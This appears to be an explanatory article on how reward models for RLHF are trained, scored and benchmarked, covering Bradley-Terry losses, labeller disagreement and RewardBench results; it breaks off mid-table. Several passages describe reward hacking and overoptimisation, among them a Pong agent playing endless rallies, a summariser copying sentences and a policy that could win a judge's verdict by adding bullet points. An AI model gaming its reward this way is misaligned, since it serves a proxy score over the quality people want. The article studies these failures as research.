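# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how they are trained, what they cost, and how they affect control over behaviour

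## What is a reward model, and why does training use one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns one number, the answer's score. Developers train it on records of human choices between answers, so that it gives higher scores to the answers people tend to prefer. They then use it to train a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model until its answers score better. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving a numerical reward for the result, instead of by copying worked examples.

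### Why example answers are not enough

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but not the habit of answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. When Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training of the kind this section describes,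 gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and developers continue the next-token training on those answers. This helps, and RLHF normally begins with it, but it trains the model to imitate, and imitation is an imperfect measure of quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this objective doesn't distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a poorly chosen synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce careless examples along with careful ones. Good examples are expensive, and for tone, politeness or creativity there is often no single correct answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The training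 data also contains only answers to copy, with no worse answers beside them to show the model what to avoid.

So neither kind of training gives a developer a way to ask for "a better answer". A developer could try to write a formula for "better". Summarisation researchers had one called ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written summary, but critics had long complained that it tracked human judgement poorly. The same problem arises outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple approximation could satisfy the function without scrambling the egg well.

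Yet someone who could not define a good summary, or write one, can usually look at two and pick. RLHF rests on that difference.

### The three steps

Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt. Training usually starts from the supervised fine-tuned model, and developers keep a frozen copy of that starting model, called the *reference policy*.

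Training a reward model starts with collecting *comparisons*. A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, a person marks which is better, and each recorded choice is one comparison. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for its InstructGPT models, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts, which came partly from OpenAI's customers and partly from the contractors themselves.

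Next, developers make the reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network so that the preferred answer in each comparison tends to get the higher score, using a loss function based on Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons.

In the last step, developers train the policy. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more probable. The early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. The reward model scores the answer as a whole, without separate scores for individual words. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage,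 so human judgement of the new answers entered the training only through the reward model. Developers can repeat the process by collecting fresh comparisons of the improved policy's answers and refitting the reward model, though most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were of answers from the supervised models.

### The objective

What the last step maximises fits on one line:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

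Here x is a prompt, y is an answer to it from the policy π, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E[ ] is the average over prompts and the policy's answers, so the first term is high when those answers score well on average.

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, called the reference policy, π_ref. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference policy. It is computed by sampling many answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy would seldom write. The coefficient β sets the strength of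 the penalty.

Because of the penalty, the objective can favour an answer with a lower reward model score. Suppose β is 0.1. The reward model gives one answer a score of 1.5, and the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference policy to write it. The penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 0.3, so the net reward is 1.2. Another answer scores 1.7, but the policy is 10,000 times as likely as the reference policy to write it. The logarithm is then about 9.2, so the penalty is 0.92 and the net reward is 0.78.

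Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalising the policy when it moves away from its starting point. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. It also keeps the policy's answers similar to the ones the reward model saw in training, where there is some reason to trust its scores. Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text well, because RLHF had made their models worse at several standard language tasks.

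Training optimises a score called the *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *true reward*, the quality people want but nobody can compute directly. The two agree well enough on familiar answers but can differ on others. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they fitted a reward model only to clips from the beginning of training. The resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Continuing to train after the true reward starts to fall is called *overoptimisation*.

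### Why people cannot score the answers themselves

The reward model is only a proxy, and in principle people could do the scoring themselves. But Christiano and colleagues called using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

OpenAI's account of its summarisation project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the reinforcement learning ran for a million episodes, each consisting of one summary and one score. If a person needed a minute to read the post and judge the summary, a million scores would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Training would also have to pause at every update while people scored the summaries, and any rerun with a different β would need new scores because the policy would write different summaries. Stiennon and colleagues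 instead collected 64,832 comparisons, a number that contractors could manage, and used them to train a reward model that supplied the scores.

The policy keeps changing during training and almost every answer it writes is new, so a table of stored human scores would not help. Training needs a function that can score text nobody has judged by generalising from the judgements people did make. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward cut human interaction by roughly a factor of a thousand, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Most of the scores that shape the policy are therefore extrapolations, which saves human effort but risks errors.

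### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Researchers had been learning rewards from human ratings and rankings for years, mostly on small problems, before Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that came closer to the stated task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 choices were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the task's real reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 choices, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also tested the method on a task with no real reward to compare against. Using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that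 is hard to define with a formula.

The move to language did not go smoothly at first. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI used 60,000 human labels to train a model to summarise text, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the text. OpenAI had asked the labellers only to make sure that summaries were accurate, and they preferred copied sentences because those were accurate. The training matched the labellers' preferences, but those were not the preferences the researchers had in mind.

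Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into training and monitoring their labellers. They gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their choices, until labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another. The models were trained to summarise Reddit posts. Judges compared their summaries with those written by the posts' authors. They preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, since labellers liked longer summaries and the policy learned to write them, but correcting for length reduced the gain by only about five percentage points.

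InstructGPT applied the same method to instructions in general rather than to one task. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of RLHF, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. At equal size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. The comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning is a better test of what the reward model adds, and labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. The people making these judgements were much like those who supplied the training data, and Ouyang and colleagues claimed alignment only with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. The results were still good enough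 for OpenAI to make the InstructGPT models the default on its programming interface, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

### Present practice

ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and in early 2023 most of the interest in what developers do to a model after pretraining was in RLHF. Lambert now describes it as "just one piece of post-training". When a computer can check an answer, developers often reward correctness directly instead of using a preference score. For example, they can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run a program's tests. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

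For open-ended tasks, developers can also use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria by which a judge, usually another language model, scores an answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics as the kinds of reward used in post-training, and notes that developers may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness. Combining kinds of reward seems to help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work that got better results by using automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions than by using either alone. In most systems that combine rewards, any learned preference score is one of several signals.

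*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes post-training without a conventional reward model that outputs only a number. Rules and test cases handle the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, DeepSeek wrote rubric-guided training data and used the policy itself as the judge, training it by reinforcement learning to judge and answer at the same time. The judge still learns from human annotations, but according to the report it needs "only a minimal set".

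## How is a reward model trained from human comparisons?

Training a reward model starts with collecting prompts, which determine the situations the comparisons cover. For the InstructGPT reward model, customers supplied about four fifths of the training prompts and labellers wrote the rest. Ouyang and colleagues needed the labellers' prompts to get started because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. They took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, and removed personal details. Of the resulting prompts, 45.6% asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions, and 11.2% asked for ideas. Over 96% of the data was in English, so the comparisons contained little information about answers in other languages, such as Portuguese.

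The candidate answers come from language models and should resemble what the policy will later write, because the reward model will have to score the policy's answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of language models, describes one way to do this. Each labeller wrote a prompt and then saw two answers to it from two versions of the model. Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, so that the answers would differ. It collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered fresh ones from the newest version before each round of training, since a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of answer it was not trained on. By the end Meta had collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, which it mixed with about 1.5 million from public datasets.

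### What labellers see and decide

An InstructGPT labeller first rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. The labeller then ranked all the answers to that prompt from best to worst. Labellers could rank answers as tied, but OpenAI left tied pairs out of training.

Labellers also worked from written instructions, which changed over the project. While they produced training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because it cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Instructions affect a reward model only through the choices labellers make while following them, so this one was trained on choices made under a different priority from the one OpenAI used to judge the finished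 policy.

Meta handled the same conflict by training one reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of safety. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, might be helpful but are unsafe, so labellers judged the two qualities separately, under different guidelines. Meta also left out comparisons in which a labeller preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, on the grounds that safer answers should also be the better ones.

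One reason to have labellers compare answers, rather than just mark them, is that marks are coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), labellers at the data company Scale AI both marked and compared the same pairs of answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness mark on a five-point scale, labellers still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. Marks also need to mean the same thing to everyone. A strict labeller may give a 3 where a generous one gives a 4, but their comparisons agree if both prefer the same answer.

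Many developers now ask labellers how strongly they prefer an answer, as well as which one they prefer. Meta's labellers chose from four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an extra step in which labellers could improve the answer they had chosen. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one ranked highest. Meta then trained only on pairs where the labeller had marked the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". Wang and colleagues offered six grades, three in each direction, with no option for a tie, because they wanted labellers to look harder at small differences. They added a seventh option for pairs in which neither answer was any good.

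Wang and colleagues also sent each pair to between three and five people. The raw labels agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart and another 22% on which the average label was no preference. Agreement rose to 0.88, and 7,118 pairs remained.

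### From rankings to pairs

A labeller who ranks several answers produces a comparison for every pair of them. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Collecting 36 comparisons as separate pairs would mean reading 72 answers, so OpenAI showed its labellers between four and nine answers at a time.

The 36 pairs are not independent, though, because they all concern the same prompt and each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses, so that each prompt produced one grouped update. As Lambert points out, the averaging also stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt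 with four. Grouping the pairs also saves computation, because the network processes each answer once instead of once for every pair.

A reward model can also be trained on the whole ranking at once. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a loss based on the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. With only two answers, the Plackett-Luce model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

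### Turning a language model into a scorer

A language model represents each token of a text as a vector, a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. A new final layer, called a *scalar head*, turns the language model into a reward model. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the products to get the score. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, the vector in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 entries, so the head has only about that many weights. Almost everything else in the reward model comes from the language model, although training adjusts all of it.

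The head usually uses the vector at the last token, which is often a special token that marks the end of the text. In these models, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector depends on the whole prompt and answer.

The choice of starting model matters because the head is so small. Meta built the Llama 2 reward models from versions of the chat model itself, so that the reward model and the policy would have the same knowledge. Otherwise the reward model might favour invented facts that it could not recognise as false. For Llama 3, Meta started from the pretrained model instead. OpenAI used a version of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets, and found that plain GPT-3 or the supervised fine-tuned model worked about as well. Wang and colleagues, however, found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct,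 which already had chat training, made a better reward model than either the pretrained Llama-3.1-70B or Nemotron-4 340B, a model almost five times as large. A reward model can also inherit preferences from its starting model.

Meta found that larger reward models were more accurate when trained on the same amount of data, and that accuracy was still rising with the largest models and datasets it tried. OpenAI nevertheless used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every InstructGPT policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning with it would have needed much more compute. Stability was especially important because OpenAI also used the reward model as the starting point for the value function, a second network that PPO uses to estimate how much reward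 an answer will earn.

### The loss function

Training needs a rule that turns each recorded choice into an adjustment of the network. Bradley and Terry's model supplies one. It gives every item a positive strength, p, and assumes that the chance of A being preferred to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An answer twice as strong as another should win two comparisons out of three. A network's output can be negative, however, so developers write the strength as an exponential, p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

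P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores.

The next step is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the problem into one of making a loss small. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it, the loss for one comparison is

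loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is σ(0.8), or 0.69. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chose B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.31, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17.

The formula also determines how strongly each comparison pushes the two scores apart or together. The strength of this push equals the probability the model had given to the choice the labeller did not make, which is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B. For a pair that the model already orders correctly with a gap of 4, it is only about 0.02, so training concentrates on pairs that the model orders wrongly or scores close together.

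Now suppose many people compare A and B, and 69% of them choose A. The loss is lowest when A's score is 0.8 above B's. At that gap the pushes cancel out, because 69% of the comparisons push the scores apart with a force of 0.31 and 31% push them together with a force of 0.69. The score gap therefore estimates how lopsided people's choices would be. If everyone chose A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. This is one reason to stop training early, and developers commonly train a reward model for a single pass over the data.

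In practice, hardly any pair of answers is compared more than once. Sports leagues and public chatbot rankings use the same Bradley-Terry model but have many more comparisons per competitor. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a ranking of 130 chatbots based on 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. A reward model has to estimate scores for N answers from about N/2 comparisons, and then score answers that nobody has compared. It can do this only because the score is a function of the text's vector, so a choice between two answers also shifts the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons and a true reward that varies smoothly with the vector, the learned scores approach the true ones, apart from an unknown constant.

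### Why the scores have no natural zero

The constant is unknown because it doesn't affect the loss. If 5 is added to both scores in the example, they become 6.2 and 5.4, but the gap is still 0.8, the probability 0.69 and the loss 0.37. Since both answers in a comparison normally belong to the same prompt, the constant could be different for every prompt. So if an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, the first isn't necessarily better. One of the Bradley-Terry reward models that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores ranging from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard set of test answers.

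Developers normalise the scores before they use them. Ouyang and colleagues shifted every score by the same amount so that answers written by labellers averaged 0. A positive score then meant, roughly, that an answer was better than the average human-written example. A single shift can't remove offsets that differ between prompts, but these don't change which policy is best under the training objective, since adding 5 to the score of every possible answer to a prompt raises them all equally.

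Doubling the scores, however, would double the gap in the example to 1.6 and raise the predicted probability to 0.83, so the comparisons determine the scores' scale. That scale also matters when the policy is trained, because doubling every score has the same effect on the policy's objective as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty.

### Using the strength of a preference

The basic loss treats "negligibly better" and "significantly better" alike. For Llama 2, Meta added a *margin*, m, which was larger for stronger preferences:

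loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With a score gap of 0.8 and a margin of 1, the loss is 0.80 instead of 0.37, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta reported that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which collected marks from AI models instead of people, used the difference between the two answers' marks as the margin. It rescaled the margins to at most 1 because datasets with different marking scales had made training unstable. The benefit seems to fade with more data, so Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

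A reward model can also be trained by regression, without comparisons. Labellers mark each answer separately, and training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and the mark. Each score can then be interpreted on its own. On the scale Wang and colleagues used, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a developer can keep every answer that scores above 3. With Bradley-Terry scores, a developer can only keep the best of several answers to the same prompt.

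It was hard to say which method made better reward models, because datasets usually had either marks or comparisons, and converting marks into comparisons had worked poorly in early experiments. Wang and colleagues had collected both for the same prompts and answers, so they could train each kind of reward model on labels that people had given for that purpose. They also tried a *scaled* loss, which multiplies the basic loss by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), as if stronger preferences appeared in the data two or three times. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measured how often a model scored the better answer higher.

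| Training method | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, basic loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then basic Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley-Terry with margin | 93.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

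The best regression model and the best pure Bradley-Terry model differ by 0.3 points, or roughly ten of the 2,985 prompts, which is too small a difference to favour either. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them. Training on marks first and comparisons second did better than training on either alone, but only with the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues also had labellers write down the reasons for their choices, but these did not improve accuracy. A model trained to write such reasons before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to name it scored 90.0.

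All of this comes from one small dataset and one starting model. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes two reward models that did very well on the same benchmark, also compared several losses and favoured the basic one. Some alternatives were slightly more accurate on difficult chat, safety or reasoning prompts, but less accurate on ordinary chat.

### Is the Bradley-Terry model needed at all?

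Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't always have to predict how many people would prefer one answer to another, which is harder than putting the answers in the right order. The right order is enough for *best-of-n*, a common use of reward models in which a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. They propose using an ordinary classifier instead, which looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's confidence serves as the score.

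Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 training runs, using answers from six language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. To make so many runs practical, they trained small networks, or sets of decision trees, on fixed vectors from a 2-billion-parameter language model. They used existing reward models instead of human labellers and added artificial errors to between 5% and 38% of the labels, more often when two answers were close in quality. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 answers, and scored its choices with the reward models that had supplied the labels. The classifiers usually did better, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human labels are seldom that accurate. Two InstructGPT labellers agreed on about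 73% of comparisons, and this level of agreement also limits how accurate any reward model can appear to be.

The argument about order is weaker for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. The policy's objective weighs scores against the KL penalty, so the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. In the earlier example, an answer scoring 1.7 had a lower net reward than one scoring 1.5. If a different method of training the reward model kept the order but raised the 1.7 to 2.5, that answer's net reward would rise to 1.58, above the other's 1.2, and the policy would learn to favour it. Sun and colleagues didn't train any policies, so they didn't test this effect.

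The paper's other main result is that comparing answers to different prompts gave better reward models in its experiments than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often very similar, which makes labels error-prone. Comparing across prompts would also give the scores for different prompts a common zero. But the simulated labellers could score any answer, and it is less clear how a person should judge whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of tax law.

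### What the model assumes about people

Sun and colleagues also spell out what has to be true of labellers for the Bradley-Terry formula to hold. Every answer to a prompt has one fixed value. Each labeller perceives that value with some personal error and picks whichever answer seems better. The difference between the errors on two answers is random, and follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. (If it followed a normal distribution instead, the result would be Thurstone's model of 1927, which has a very similar curve.)

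These assumptions imply that labellers' mistakes depend only on how far apart two answers are in value, which is partly right. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of the pairs they marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better/unsure", and labellers also agreed with each other more often on the clearer pairs. But other things can affect a choice. In Wang and colleagues' data, labellers preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or labellers may favour the answer they read last. Difficulty also matters. If labellers can't follow either of two long proofs, they will choose almost at random, and the fitted scores will be close together even if one proof is correct and the other is worthless.

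The formula also requires preferences to be consistent. If 69% of people prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, the score gaps add up to 1.6 and the model predicts that 83% will prefer A to C. But a group's preferences can be inconsistent even if each member's are consistent. For example, if three equal groups of labellers rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of all labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair.

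The assumption that everyone shares a single scale matters most when labellers disagree systematically. Suppose 70% of labellers always prefer a brief answer and 30% always prefer a detailed one. The fitted gap between the two scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the brief answer. The gap would be the same if every labeller slightly preferred the brief answer and chose the detailed one 30% of the time by mistake. The loss treats the minority's consistent preference as noise, and the two situations can't be distinguished from the final scores. The basic loss also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, though the minority might care much more than the majority.

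With more than two answers, the fitted scores can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A-B-C, the other 40% rank them B-C-A, and each pair is compared equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two answers. Yet the best-fitting scores are about 1.2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. B scores highest because it always beats C, while the minority ranks A last. One could defend this outcome, since B is everyone's first or second choice, but no one decided on it. If the developers had compared only A with B, A would have had the higher score. When labellers disagree systematically, the order of two answers can thus depend on which other answers are in the data.

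How much this matters depends on how much labellers differ. Ouyang and colleagues divided theirs into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. So tastes differed little between groups, but OpenAI had hired these labellers partly because they agreed with its researchers, and a broader population might well be more divided.

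The network can represent some disagreement if the prompt reveals it, for instance when a user asks for a detailed answer. Otherwise developers tend to remove the disagreement from the data. Wang and colleagues filtered out the pairs on which labellers were split, and a reward model trained on the remaining pairs has to score such answers by extrapolating from cases in which people agreed.

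## How can one tell whether a reward model is good?

The usual measure is *ranking accuracy*. Developers set some comparisons aside, train the reward model on the rest, and then count how often it scores the labeller's preferred answer higher in the ones set aside. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Even an ideal reward model would fall short of 100%, because labellers contradict one another. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the labeller's choice 70 to 72% of the time, while two of the labellers hired by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

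A reward model can in principle do better than that, because it can learn what most labellers prefer, while any one labeller is sometimes in the minority. How much better depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose that on every pair 84% of labellers favour the same answer. Two labellers will then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and a reward model that always picks the majority's answer will match a given labeller's choice 84% of the time. If labellers are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them will still agree about 73% of the time, but no reward model can match a given labeller's choice more often than that. The highest accuracy possible for InstructGPT's reward model was somewhere between these two figures.

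The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy also depends on whose choice counts as correct. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced a single labeller's choice with the majority choice of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A reward model that predicts the majority well may still predict a particular user badly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of good answers of which only one meets a particular user's criteria. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area. That figure probably overstates how well it predicts individual preferences, because the main test left out the user's history. The model had little to go on except general quality, and human raters had given the rejected answers slightly lower marks for general quality.

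### RewardBench 2

One way to avoid labellers' disagreements is to test reward models on questions to which some answers are demonstrably wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real chatbot users. Outside the "ties" domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Guessing at random would succeed 25% of the time.

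| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers separated right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged each answer's accuracy and had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria for when to refuse, then a check by hand |
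| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers replied to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Hand-made questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow |

In the ties domain, every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. No other part of the benchmark considers the spacing of the scores as well as their order. The final score is the unweighted average of the scores in the six domains.

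Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong ones. A model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would do this only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The top model when the paper appeared, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1, with 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instructions.

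Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in use. For best-of-n, they had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. For each of 113 reward models, they took the answer it scored highest on each question and checked how good those answers were. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

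Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The benchmark helped to identify the weakest reward models, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest scorers, which had been trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, did much worse and often failed to improve the policy at all. Llama 3.1 Instruct shares a pretrained base model with the Tülu policy but had different training afterwards. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues concluded that accuracy on such benchmarks is a prerequisite for good RLHF but "not sufficient". They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished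 reward model.

Best-of-n is less demanding of a reward model than reinforcement learning because it leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the answers that the reward model must score next, so a weakness that rarely matters at first can become the main problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that, with a small Llama policy, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model and two alternatives did about equally well in best-of-n, but the policies trained with the two alternatives quickly got worse under PPO.

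### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A *generative reward model*, or judge, is a language model that reads two answers and names the better one, often after writing out its reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B as judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

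Lai and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, and the other is clinical. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that bullet points are easy to scan. A benchmark counts this as a success, but in training a policy could get the same verdict by adding bullet points to unsympathetic replies.

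To measure the problem, they had Gemini-3-Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. The proportion of correct verdicts with unsound reasons differed widely between the two judges:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B (%) | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
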